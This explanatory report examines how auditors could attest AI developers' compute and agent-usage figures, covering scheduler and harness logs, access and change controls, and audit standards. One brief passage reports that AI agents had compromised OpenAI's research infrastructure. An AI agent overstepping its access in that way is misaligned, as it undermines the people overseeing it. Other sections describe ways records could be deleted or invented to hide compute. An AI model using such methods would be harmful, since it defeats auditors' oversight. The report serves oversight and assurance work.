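# IT general controls and tamper-evident logging as preconditions for attesting AI usage and compute records

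## Which records lie behind a reported figure for compute or AI usage?

Companies that develop AI systems have begun to publish figures on how much computing power ("compute") their research uses and how much of that research AI agents do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Analysts calculate these figures from log entries that computers write during the work. An outsider who relies on the total therefore also relies on those entries, and on every person and program able to change them.

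IT general controls and tamper-evident logs are of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which records a given figure comes from. Accountants test the controls, which apply to a whole computer system and cover who has access to it, how its programs change and how its operators run it. Engineers build the logs so that a short mathematical fingerprint ties each entry to the ones before it, and a later change leaves a mismatch.

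### What developers report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Inference means running a trained model, and API prices are what outside customers pay per token (a fragment of a word). The $600 is therefore a token count multiplied by list prices, and it need not match any money paid. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time. Fortune (2026) repeated the ratio within days, and OpenAI reused it in a later post for business readers, *the work now within reach*.

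A third set of numbers covers GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI computation. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra class of models to higher-security environments, adding to limits dating from July, when agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the following week the GPU allocation of Astra-class jobs fell by a further 59.2 percent and that of other model classes rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the change and B is the allocation of all other classes, then 0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class jobs therefore held roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed before the change, and the total fell by about 2 percent, which fits the company's description of it as largely unchanged. This calculation shows only that the percentages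 are consistent with one another, and they would be just as consistent if the data omitted a whole cluster or half the Astra-class jobs were mislabelled.

OpenAI says its metrics of coding-agent use cover "most, but not all, usage" because tools and systems change so quickly. The missing part could be 2 percent or 30, and the gap can distort trends as well as levels. The programmer Simon Willison describes the company's chart of daily spending per researcher as flat at about $150 to $165 into July, then climbing steeply to roughly $600 by late August. That rise could come from heavier use, a more expensive model, or a tool whose usage only then began to appear on the dashboard. A reader would need the underlying records, not just the chart, to distinguish between these explanations.

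OpenAI chose these measures itself. In March 2026 a group around GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, had proposed a wider set of fourteen. Two of the metrics from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, depend directly on compute and usage records. One is the distribution of compute, counted in operations, across the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. A shift towards internal inference, relative to what customers use, would suggest that agents are doing more of the research. The other is the capital share of research spending:

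100 × (compute costs for R&D) ÷ (total R&D spending on labour, compute and everything else)

Chan and colleagues rate both as fairly easy to collect, since companies already track compute closely to manage costs. They suggest that one classifier could tag the jobs submitted to a cluster and another could tag internal agent logs. They are less confident that the results can be proven, because companies would gather the numbers themselves, and a company that feared government intervention could understate its automation. They therefore want independent third parties to corroborate the results. Even the capital share can depend on job labels, because if one cluster both serves customers and runs research, the bill for its chips does not separate the two.

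### From a quarterly compute total back to the chip

A developer might report how many chip-hours (one chip reserved for one hour) its research used in the third quarter. An analyst would get that number by querying an accounting database. The entries in the database come from the job scheduler, the program that determines which job runs on which chips and when. Slurm, an open-source scheduler, is a convenient example because SchedMD, the company behind it, documents every stage. A large AI developer may use a different scheduler, but it will need equivalent parts.

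Slurm's controller generates a record for each job and passes it to a second program, SlurmDBD, which writes it to a MySQL or MariaDB database. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the controller queues its records while SlurmDBD is down but starts to drop messages once the queue is full, so records can be lost before they reach the database. Administrators can also set the database to purge old records, with or without keeping an archive copy.

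The surviving entry is the scheduler record, which shows who ran the job, on which chips, and when it started and ended. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, lists over a hundred fields, but a compute total needs only a handful. The three invented records below include only those fields.

| Job ID | Account | GPUs allocated | Start | End | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
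| 4101 | pretraining | 512 | 30 June, 18:00 | 1 July, 06:00 | completed |
| 4102 | evaluations | 64 | 2 July, 09:00 | 2 July, 14:30 | completed |
| 4103 | rl-research | 256 | 3 July, 00:00 | 3 July, 10:00 | node failure |

The account is the project or team the job belongs to, and the person who submits the job typically specifies the account. Job 4101 ran for twelve hours, but only six of them fall in the third quarter, so it contributes 512 × 6 = 3,072 chip-hours. Job 4102 adds 64 × 5.5 = 352 and job 4103 adds 256 × 10 = 2,560. The total is 5,984 chip-hours.

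An analyst could defend other answers from the same three records. Counting job 4101 in full gives 9,056 chip-hours, which is the result unless the analyst sets the command to cut off run times at the edge of the period. Leaving out job 4103 because it crashed gives 3,424. By default, the command covers only the local cluster and the time since midnight, and it shows only the latest run of a job that went back into the queue. If job 4103 had been requeued after it failed, the default query would have left out the first run's 2,560 chip-hours without warning. SchedMD defines CPU time as elapsed time multiplied by the number of CPUs, but the command has no equivalent field for GPUs, so the analyst has to calculate GPU time from the list of allocated resources. That list may not include GPUs, because Slurm's accounting does not track them by default, according to SchedMD's manual for the administrators'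 command, *sacctmgr*.

Chip-hours measure how long chips were reserved, not how many operations they performed. A chip waiting for data accumulates chip-hours at the same rate as one running at full speed. The 5,984 chip-hours above come to about 21.5 million chip-seconds. On a chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, jobs that reached 40 percent of the peak would have performed about 8.6 × 10^21 operations, and jobs that reached 10 percent about 2.2 × 10^21. The fields in the table would be identical in both cases. The compute metric that Chan and colleagues propose counts operations, so calculating it requires the chip model, the number format and a measurement of how busy the chips were, in addition to scheduler records.

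### From an agent-hours total back to the model call

An agent-hours total comes from a similar chain of records, though the formats are less settled. The chain starts with the model call, a request to a server that runs the model. The call is made by the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its log. The harness sends its log entries to a collector, which adds them to a usage store. The dashboard shows the result of a query that someone has written on that store.

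The agent usage record is the log of what an agent was asked, which model and tool calls it made, and how long it ran. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring, has drafted standard fields for this record. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the conversation's identifier, the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that answered, and the numbers of input and output tokens. They also define a separate type of entry for running a tool. In April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", and the token counts were recommended but not required.

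Actual harnesses record much the same things. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, logs: the start of each conversation, each request to the model, each decision to allow or refuse a tool, and each tool's result with its duration. The token counts arrive with the model's streamed reply. An OpenAI engineer wrote in March that the company already uses these logs, including tool calls, arguments and outputs, for internal IT and security monitoring (owenlin0, 2026, *feat(otel): safe tracing*). OpenAI could therefore plausibly support an agent-hours figure with detailed records, but this doesn't establish that the 3.1 ratio came from them.

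The main weakness of these records is incomplete coverage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports usage data to the customer's collector only after someone turns the export on, and it omits prompt text and tool-call details unless someone enables them. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a developer's own setting can still disable part of the export unless administrators have locked that setting centrally. The developer can then keep working as before without the agent's hours reaching the store.

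The number of agent-hours also depends on which hours are counted. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 agent-workdays into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. Relying on another outlet, it takes the total to include subagents, the helpers that one agent starts to do part of its task. OpenAI's own text says subagents are included in a different measure, the number of agents running at once. If an agent runs for two hours and starts three subagents that run for an hour each, the same log can support a total of two agent-hours without the subagents or five with them. Time that an agent spends waiting for a human to approve a step could also be counted or left out. The ratio's denominator depends on who counts as a researcher, and OpenAI includes every member of its research organisation, even those who build infrastructure or manage projects.

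Who or what can write the records differs at each stage of the two paths. The table uses Slurm as the example for compute and an OpenTelemetry export for agents.

| Where the data sits | What it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler controller | Jobs in progress and records not yet sent | The scheduler and its administrators |
| Accounting database | Scheduler records | SlurmDBD, anyone with its database password, database administrators, Slurm administrators and, for a few fields, the job's owner |
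| Harness log | Sessions, model calls, tool calls | The harness, under settings that the developer may control |
| Usage store | Entries from many harnesses | The collector, its administrators and any program with credentials to send it data |
| Query, spreadsheet or dashboard | Totals | The analyst and anyone else who can edit the query |

### What an auditor means by a reliable record

To decide whether a figure is right, auditors check several properties separately, since each needs its own test. Integrity means that nobody has changed the recorded entries since the system wrote them. Completeness means that the record includes every event it should. Occurrence means that every recorded event happened. Accuracy means that the details of each entry are correct, which for a job means the right chips, times and account. The tests for occurrence and completeness run in opposite directions.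 To test occurrence, an auditor picks job 4102 from the database and looks for evidence elsewhere that 64 chips were busy that morning. To test completeness, the auditor must start outside the database, for example with a chip that was drawing power, and look for the job that explains it.

A record can have integrity and still be inaccurate, as a support ticket from NOAA, the United States' weather and ocean agency, shows. In *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs*, Steve (2018), an administrator there, reported that job 713 had finished after 52 seconds, according to the scheduler's e-mail, while the database still listed it as running. A SchedMD engineer attributed this to a bug that could lose accounting records and offered two repairs. The standard tool would set the job's end time equal to its start time, or the administrator could back up the database and correct the entry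 by hand, using the run time from the e-mail. The job had held 16 processors, so its true usage was 832 processor-seconds. The standard repair would have recorded zero, and leaving the entry alone would have let its recorded usage grow indefinitely. Only the manual edit would have made the record correct. An auditor should therefore not treat every edit as a sign of fraud, but does need to see who made it, when, and on what evidence.

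The word "attestation" has two meanings in this field. In American accounting, it means an independent practitioner's report on someone else's claim. A clearer name for this is "assurance engagement", which is work in which an independent practitioner tests a stated figure or claim against fixed criteria and gives a conclusion. In computer security, attestation means a statement that identifies a chip and the software it started, signed with a key held in that chip. This can be called "hardware attestation". The signed statement can serve as evidence in an assurance engagement, but it contains no judgement about whether a quarterly total is fair.

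Assurance engagements come at two levels. For reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that the chip-hour total is fairly stated in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to matter to the people who use the figure. For a compute total, the practitioner would usually test the controls over the database, rerun the query and trace a sample of jobs back to the machines. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning staff and comparing the figure with other periods or other data. Its conclusion is weaker and worded as a negative: nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Both levels need criteria set in advance, because an auditor cannot test an agent-hours total until the company has fixed in writing whether subagents count.

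### Where a figure can go wrong

A false total can arise at any stage of either path, by accident or by design. Five faults cover most of the ground.

- A source is missing. The query leaves out a cluster, or a team adopts a harness that does not report to the usage store. Completeness fails, and every entry that remains can be perfectly sound. OpenAI's "most, but not all" is an open admission of a gap of this kind.

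- A job carries the wrong label. At NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, Rundall (2023), in *change account on a job that has completed*, asked SchedMD for a way to move finished jobs to another account, because users sometimes picked the wrong one and staff sometimes gave them access to accounts they should not have had. SchedMD had no supported method at the time, though its staff thought a change to the database alone was feasible. Such errors leave total chip-hours untouched and shift them between categories. That makes them harmless for a total and serious for a claim about how much compute goes to safety research.

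- Someone changes the query. If last quarter's version counted crashed jobs and this quarter's does not, the trend moves although nothing happened on the cluster. The scheduler records pass every test, since the fault is in a few lines of code that may have no owner and no history.

- Someone edits an entry. Slurm's administrative command can overwrite the resources recorded for a completed job, and SchedMD warns that the original value is then lost. Turning job 4101's 512 chips into 51 would take one command and would remove about 2,800 chip-hours from the quarter.

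- Someone invents an entry. A program with credentials for the usage store can send it a well-formed session that no agent ever ran. A company might want such entries to make its agents look busier than they are. On the compute side, a fictitious job with a harmless label could account for chips that were in fact running something the company preferred not to declare.

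## Why do auditors test general controls before they rely on a report?

An auditor who reruns the query behind the 5,984 chip-hours will get the same total, but the rerun checks only the addition, not the entries. If an administrator had cut job 4101's record from 512 chips to 51 before the analyst first ran the query, the published figure would have been 3,218, and the auditor's rerun would also have given 3,218. To trust the entries, the auditor needs evidence about the weeks before the rerun: who could change the records and the programs that write them, and whether anyone did so improperly. Much of that evidence comes from the company's IT general controls.

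### From the figure down to the controls

A published total depends on a report, which for compute is usually the output of a database query. The report is right only if the programs behind it follow the right logic. The scheduler has to record when each job started and ended, SlurmDBD has to pass those times on to the database, and the query has to treat crashed and requeued jobs as the criteria prescribe. An auditor can check all of this on a particular day, but the result holds for other days only if nobody changed the programs in the meantime or the company tested and approved every change. Even if the logic is correct, the total can be wrong if somebody edits the data. The auditor therefore also has to know who had privileged access, meaning rights to change data, settings or logs directly, bypassing the normal controls.

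An agent-hours total depends on a similar sequence, from the dashboard back through the query and the usage store to the harness. If a new release of the harness stopped counting the time an agent waits for approval, that small change would lower the total without anyone editing a record.

General controls support application controls, which are checks inside a single program, such as a rule that rejects a job with no project code. Manual checks depend on general controls too. A manager might review a weekly list of chip-hours by team and question anything odd, but if the list omits a cluster, the manager can't spot unusual use of it. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, says that any control that uses a system's reports works only as well as the controls over the accuracy and completeness of the data.

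A large company has hundreds of systems, most of which don't affect a given figure. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *The GAIT Methodology* (2022) is a guide to choosing which general controls to examine, starting from the risks that matter. For a chip-hour total, auditors would test controls over the accounting database, the scheduler's configuration and the place where analysts keep the query, but would not need to test who can log in to the travel-expenses system.

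### How one test can cover a whole quarter

People apply a manual check differently from day to day. If a manager is supposed to review job labels every Friday, watching one review proves little about the quarter's other twelve, so the auditor has to sample several. A program treats the same input the same way every time, so an auditor who submits a job with no project code and sees the scheduler reject it has in effect tested every such submission, as long as the rule doesn't change.

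That last condition is the difficult one. Suppose the auditor runs the test on 15 July and again on 30 September, and the scheduler rejects the job both times. An engineer could have switched the rule off on 1 August to run an urgent experiment and restored it on 21 August. Both tests would then have missed the 20 days of the 92-day quarter when the rule was inactive. Testing on more days might catch the gap. A complete list of configuration changes, with a name and an approval beside each, would show it directly, provided the engineer could not edit the list.

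In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under its *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor who wants to rely on a control when auditing a set of accounts needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance. An opinion on the controls themselves applies to a single date, and evidence from a shorter period can support it. A developer that repaired its access controls on 15 September might therefore pass an assessment dated 30 September, even though its compute figure for the quarter would still rest on almost eleven weeks of weak controls.

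The same logic allows auditors to rely on a test from an earlier year, which the PCAOB calls "benchmarking". The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test if two conditions are met. First, the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, for example by checking a report of when the company compiled its live programs. After some years, the auditor has to set a new baseline.

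Benchmarking works best for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. It should work fairly well for a scheduler that stays on one version, although Slurm is open source and a large AI developer may well modify it. It works poorly for agent harnesses because they change quickly. OpenAI cites rapid change in its tools as the reason its usage data are incomplete.

A control can also fail while its code stays the same, because many programs read from tables, and anyone who can edit a table can change the program's output. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day similarly depends on a list of API prices, and any split of compute by purpose depends on a table that assigns accounts to categories.

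General controls preserve what a program does, whether it is right or wrong. A bug left a 52-second NOAA job marked "running" in the accounting database, and it could have persisted even under flawless access and change controls. An auditor therefore needs to test the program's logic as well as get evidence that the logic hasn't changed.

### What the auditing standards require

Many countries outside the United States adopt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019) covers how auditors identify the risks of a material error. Singapore's professional body for accountants, ISCA, based its *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021) on that standard. SSA 315 defines general IT controls as controls over a company's IT processes that support the continued proper operation of its systems, including the continued working of the checks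 inside programs and the "integrity" of information. Integrity is broader here than in computer security because it includes completeness, accuracy and validity as well as freedom from later changes.

The standard sets out an order of work:

1. The auditor identifies the controls that address risks of a material error in the accounts, including any the auditor plans to rely on.
2. For those controls, the auditor identifies the programs, databases and other systems on which they depend.
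3. The auditor works out what could go wrong in those systems. The typical risks are unauthorised access, unauthorised changes to programs, and changes to data through direct access to the database.
4. The auditor identifies the general controls that address these risks, judges whether their design is sound and establishes that the company actually uses them. Asking staff is not enough.

At the end of this sequence, the auditor knows that the controls exist and could work, but needs further tests to determine whether they worked throughout the period. For an automated control, ISCA allows the auditor to test the general controls that keep it running consistently instead of repeatedly testing the automated control itself.

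The PCAOB's *AS 1105* sets a more direct rule for American auditors who use company-produced information, such as reports, as evidence. They must test the information's accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, including general controls where applicable. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. If a claim was about research alone, a chip-hour total that combined research with customer service would fail this second requirement, however well the company protected its database.

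Audit firms have defended the choice that rule gives auditors. When the PCAOB proposed new wording on electronic information that a company receives from outsiders, such as a supplier's invoice, the Center for Audit Quality (2023) objected that the draft seemed to require tests of general controls whenever an auditor chose to test controls. The group wanted the extent of testing to depend on the auditor's assessment of risk. The final amendments (Federal Register, 2024) were meant to emphasise controls over IT, but the text now in force still lets the auditor test either whether the company modified the information or the controls over how the company received, stored and processed it. For a developer that rents chips, this would apply to a cloud provider's bill that arrives as a file and passes through the developer's own systems before the auditor sees it.

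These rules all concern financial statements. An assurance engagement on a compute figure would normally come under a different standard, ISAE 3000, but the auditor would have the same reasons to look at general controls.

### A precedent from emissions reporting

The European Union already applies this reasoning to a physical quantity. Power stations, factories and airlines in its carbon market must report their greenhouse gas emissions each year, and an independent verifier checks each report. Emissions totals resemble chip-hour totals in some ways, because companies compute both from their own instruments and databases and may have a financial reason to misstate them.

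The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) has a chapter on data management and control, with separate articles on IT, segregation of duties and corrections. According to a copy of the IT article from the legal publisher Better Regulation, *Article 61 Quality assurance of information technology*, the company must design, document, test, implement, control and maintain its IT system so that it processes "reliable, accurate and timely data". Control of the system must include access control, backup, recovery, continuity planning and security. The list does not name change control, although the duty to test and maintain the system arguably covers it.

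A companion EU regulation from 2018 governs the verifiers, and it is stricter than the American rule in one respect, because it requires them to test both the data and the controls. They must trace figures back to the primary source, recalculate them and cross-check them against outside data. They must also check the IT systems the data flow through and whether the company's controls work. The mix can vary with the risks, but good controls don't excuse the verifier from testing data.

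The European Union also sets the threshold for a material error in advance, at 5 percent of reported emissions for smaller installations and 2 percent for the largest. Five percent of 5,984 chip-hours is about 299, so if job 4102 had never run, the error of 352 chip-hours would be material by that standard. A verifier may also treat a smaller error as material if its nature or the circumstances justify it.

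To check that an airline has reported all its flights, emissions verifiers use air traffic records that the airline does not write, including data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. An auditor of compute records may lack such a source, because no equivalent organisation watches jobs start and finish inside a private data centre.

### Could an auditor skip the controls and test the records directly?

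There is a reasonable case for testing the records directly instead of the general controls. Both sets of standards permit this in some circumstances, and computers have made it easy. The PCAOB accepts that an auditor may examine every item in a population when software can do the work. An auditor could take every scheduler record for the quarter, recompute the total, and look for duplicates, jobs that end before they start, and chips that seem to run two exclusive jobs at once. This is far more thorough than sampling 25 jobs, and it does not require the auditor to evaluate controls such as password policy.

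Such tests find contradictions within the data, so they will miss a careful forgery or a complete omission. If a company invents a job on chips that the records show as idle, the totals still add up, and if it leaves out a whole cluster, no odd entries appear. To catch either, the auditor needs evidence from outside the database, which in an ordinary audit might be a customer's payment or a pallet in a warehouse. But a chip that ran an experiment in July is running something else by the time an auditor arrives in October. The auditor can count the chips but cannot tell from the count what they did three months earlier. Most other traces of the job are logs that the same company wrote and stored.

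More testing doesn't solve this. The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". If an interested party can edit a database, ten thousand entries from it are no more independent of that party than ten entries would be.

ISCA requires auditors to identify risks of this kind, for which direct testing alone cannot give enough evidence, and to test the controls instead. Its example is a telephone company's revenue. No observable evidence of a call exists once the call is over, so auditors typically do substantial testing of the controls that capture each call's length and record it in the billing system. An AI agent's model call is very similar, because it is also a short electronic event that only a machine records. If anything, the agent's case is harder, because telephone customers complain when they are billed for calls they never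 made, but nobody outside the company receives a bill when a developer's own agents use its own models.

Direct testing is stronger where an outsider has a record of the same events. A developer that rents all its chips could ask the cloud provider to confirm the chip-hours directly to the auditor, and the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. Similarly, a company that pays by the token for its agents to use another firm's models could ask that firm to confirm the token count. But the supplier can usually confirm only the total. The auditor would still depend on the customer's labels to tell whether the chips were training a new model or testing an old one for safety.

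The audited company operates its own controls, which weakens the argument for testing them. The PCAOB acknowledges that people can get around internal controls by colluding and that managers can override them. Good general controls make it hard for one engineer to change a figure unnoticed, but they offer much less protection if senior managers want the figure changed, because those managers decide who gets access and who approves changes. ISCA accepts that doubts about management's honesty can be so serious that an audit is impossible. This problem is more serious for a developer with a strong motive to understate its automation than for one whose staff merely mislabel jobs.

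### What happens when a general control fails

In an invented case, a developer's policy allows three people to hold administrator rights over the accounting database. No one has found a false entry, but the auditor finds that eleven people held those rights from 1 August to 4 September, 35 days of the quarter.

A failure of this kind does not automatically prevent auditors from relying on the figure. Controls can be effective without working perfectly, and a single account that stayed open for two days after its owner left would probably not matter. The PCAOB has auditors judge severity by whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error could get past the controls, and by how large that error could be. Severity does not depend on whether an error has actually happened. If eleven people could overwrite any job record, the failure would be serious on both counts.

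The PCAOB notes that a total can generally be overstated by no more than the recorded amount, but could be understated by more. If a database records 5,984 chip-hours, at most 5,984 of them are false, while the number deleted could be as high as the data centre's full capacity. If a developer might want to hide compute, the ability to delete records is therefore a greater concern than the ability to add false ones.

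The auditor next looks for a compensating control, one that would have caught the error anyway. For example, the finance team might compare the database every week with figures from the machines. This helps only if the comparison is precise enough to catch a material error and none of the eleven could alter the figures on both sides. If 5 percent is material and the finance team ignores differences below 10 percent, the comparison can miss a material error and so compensates for very little.

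The auditor can also check whether anyone used the weakness by reviewing the commands that the eleven accounts ran during those 35 days. If the eight people who should not have had access only read data, that is good evidence about the figure, but the access control was still ineffective. The PCAOB bars auditors from inferring that a control works because their direct tests found no errors. The evidence from the commands is also weak if an administrator could delete lines from the record of them.

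Because some doubt remains, the auditor extends direct testing, concentrating on August, by tracing more jobs to other sources and searching for machine activity that matches no job. This is the standard remedy in financial audits, but ISCA notes that it may not address the risk when the evidence exists only in electronic form and the general controls are weak. The auditor must then consider the effect on the audit opinion.

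The last step is to decline to rely on the system. Depending on how much of the figure is in doubt, an auditor might issue a qualified opinion that excludes the affected part, or state that no opinion is possible. Poor change control alone can lead to this outcome. In one ISCA example, a company has made significant changes to its IT with little oversight, and the auditor decides that there will probably not be enough evidence for a clean opinion. Repairing the control in September would help with the next quarter but would not make the August data reliable.

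### Do weak IT controls actually lead to wrong numbers?

Most of the statistical evidence comes from American companies. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers and auditors have had to report on the controls behind a listed company's accounts, so researchers can see which companies disclosed serious IT weaknesses. *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (Li, Peters and colleagues, 2010) is an early version of the best-known study, which *MIS Quarterly* published in full in 2012. The study examined companies' own earnings forecasts. Managers base these forecasts on internal reports, so bad data in the reports should lead to worse forecasts.

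Forecasts made from 2004 through 2008 had an average error of 3.6 percent at companies with IT weaknesses, against 1.2 percent at companies with no material weaknesses. More than half of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for company size, profitability, growth, earnings volatility, CFO turnover and the choice of a large audit firm. The link appeared stronger for weaknesses in how systems process data than for weaknesses in access and security or in how companies structure and use their systems.

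The comparison is observational, so other explanations are possible. Badly run companies may have both poor IT and poor forecasters, and auditors may look harder for weaknesses where numbers have already gone wrong. Related research on control weaknesses of all kinds partly addresses the first possibility, because it found that forecast errors also changed when the same company's controls got better or worse. The result on types of weakness matters for auditing compute records. A processing fault corrupts data every day, whereas excess access does harm only if someone uses it. These averages therefore probably reflect accidental error more than deliberate falsification, which is rarer and leaves fewer traces in forecasts.

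### The Post Office and Horizon

The same weaknesses had far worse consequences in the British Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran, kept the accounts of post office branches from around 2000. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, often based on Horizon's data. The accused had no separate record they could use to challenge that data.

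In a management letter for the year to March 2011, the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, recommended improving general controls through a stronger review of privileged access, better change management and a clearer separation of duties among the people who handled changes. It warned that unrestricted access to privileged functions could lead to unauthorised or erroneous transactions. Much of the concern was about the side of the system run by Fujitsu, an outside supplier. The PCAOB's rules likewise require auditors to consider the controls at a supplier whose services form part of the company's information system.

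In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. This access mattered even without proof that an employee had tampered with a particular account, because the branch could not have detected it.

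Ernst & Young's letter came from an audit of the Post Office's own accounts, where a £30,000 shortfall at one branch is too small to matter, though it could be the entire case in a prosecution. An auditor of compute records likewise has to set materiality for the particular claim. Relabelling job 4102, for example, would cut the share of compute spent on evaluations from 5.9 percent to zero.

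## How are access, change and data-integrity controls tested on a computing cluster?

A hypothetical cluster of 5,000 GPUs runs Slurm, and its owner publishes the chip-hours used each quarter, which were 9.11 million for July to September. Slurm's controller sends job records through SlurmDBD to the accounting database. Every night an export program copies them into a reporting table and gives each project account a category, such as pretraining or evaluations. At the end of the quarter, a query adds up the chip-hours in the table. A separate log store collects records of administrators' actions on all these machines.

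Auditors can draw their tests from published manuals. FISCAM, a US Government Accountability Office manual that includes the *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (June 2026), pairs each control with suggested audit steps. The IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) did the same for listed companies, and many of its steps still apply. Auditors also need criteria for judging the controls. They can use the company's own policies if those are sound. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Auditing Computing Infrastructure and IT Operations* (2025) also refers readers to four public frameworks, including a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

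Auditors test each control's design (whether it would work if everyone followed it) and its operation (whether people followed it all quarter). According to GAO, watching somebody perform a control provides strong evidence for that moment but no evidence for any other day. A written procedure can support the design, but it doesn't show that anybody followed it.

### Who could write to the records

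The risk is that somebody alters or deletes a job record, or wipes the log entry that would reveal this. As a control, the company's policy is to give people write access only if their work requires it and a manager approves, and to remove it when they no longer need it. A manager also reviews the full list of accounts every quarter.

To test the design, the auditor reads the policy and role definitions and looks for gaps that would remain even if everyone complied. For example, GAO warns that system administrators should not maintain the log tools or review the reports those tools produce. Here the administrators of the log store and the database have no rights over each other's systems, so the design passes.

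The test of operation starts with a list of every account that can write to the accounting database or the log store. The auditor asks an administrator to extract this list from the systems themselves, because a list from the infrastructure team's wiki would omit any account the team had forgotten, and the auditor especially wants to find those. The auditor also watches the commands run and checks their filters. A filter for active users, for example, could exclude an account that was active in July but has since been deactivated.

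An auditor testing access controls on a Slurm cluster can check the database's own permissions table, Slurm's operator and administrator roles, and SlurmDBD's configuration file. Both roles can modify anything in the accounting database. Anyone who can read the configuration file can log in to the database directly, because the file contains the database password. SchedMD therefore advises sites to make the file readable only by the account that runs SlurmDBD.

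| Source of the write access | Accounts | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the database | 5 | 1 |
| Slurm operator or administrator role | 4 | 2 |
| Full control of the database server, or access to the password file | 3 | 0 |
| Administration of the log store | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 3 |

A list made in October can miss accounts that were created and deleted during the quarter. Slurm usually keeps deleted users in its database and marks them as deleted, but according to SchedMD it completely removes entries less than a day old, to clean up typing errors. Operators can also appoint other operators, so one could create a second operator account in the morning, use it and delete it that evening without it appearing on the October list. The auditor therefore also takes every account that made a change according to the SlurmDBD and database logs and checks that it is on the list.

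The auditor next tests how access is approved, removed and reviewed. For accounts created during the quarter, the auditor compares the rights granted with those a manager approved and, as the IT Governance Institute suggests, checks that no one both requested and granted the same access. For leavers, the auditor starts from the personnel department's list of departures and looks for accounts that still work. Such lists often omit contractors, so the auditor has to get their end dates from another source, such as the purchasing department. For the 15 July access review, the auditor obtains the list the reviewer used and checks whether each removal request was carried out.

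Eleven of the 14 accounts pass. One of the other three belongs to a contractor who left on 11 July. Another belongs to an engineer who changed teams in June. The reviewer marked the account's role for removal in July, but nobody removed it. The third is the export program's service account, which can write to the accounting database but only needs to read it.

The auditor then checks the log store, which none of the three accounts can alter, to see whether anyone used these rights. The entries show no login by the contractor after 11 July and only reads by the export program. But on 3 September, a command run from the engineer's account under this role overwrote the GPU counts of 17 jobs that had finished in August, raising each from 8 chips to 64.

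Slurm doesn't keep the old values, so the auditor retrieves them from the backup of 31 August. The job records show that each job held eight machines with eight chips each, so 64 was correct. Each job ran for ten hours, so the edit correctly added 17 jobs × 56 chips × 10 hours = 9,520 chip-hours. The auditor still reports that the access control failed, although this edit made the figure more accurate.

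The auditor keeps the extraction commands with their raw output, the approvals, the departure list, the review and the relevant log lines. Each item includes a date and the name of the person who supplied it, so another auditor could repeat the test.

### Which changes went live

A change to a program or a setting can corrupt every later record. One Slurm setting, "nojobs", stops the accounting system from storing job records. SchedMD offers it for sites that want to enforce limits but don't care about usage figures. Under the company's control, someone other than the author approves each change, tests run before it goes live, and the author can't deploy it alone. To test the design, the auditor checks that these rules cover settings, the table of categories and the report query as well as ordinary programs.

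Most companies record change requests in a ticket system and deploy the changes through a deployment system. The auditor selects changes to test from the deployment system and checks whether each one was approved. Selecting from the tickets would miss any change made without a request, because it would have no ticket.

The deployment system lists 1,900 changes for the quarter. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor checks the date range and filters used to produce it and looks for gaps in the numbering. The list would still omit any file that somebody copied straight onto a server, so the auditor also compares a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of each running program with the hash of the version last deployed.

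Some changes never go through the deployment system. Analysts may edit a dashboard's query in a web browser, and a new version of Slurm arrives as a software package. Upgrades can change which records are kept. *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, a post on SchedMD's mailing list, reports that Slurm 26.05 introduced options to purge stored job scripts, which the release notes do not mention. GAO lets auditors combine changes to several systems into one population only if the changes all go through a consistent approval process. Slurm upgrades don't, so the auditor treats them as a separate population and examines both of the quarter's upgrades.

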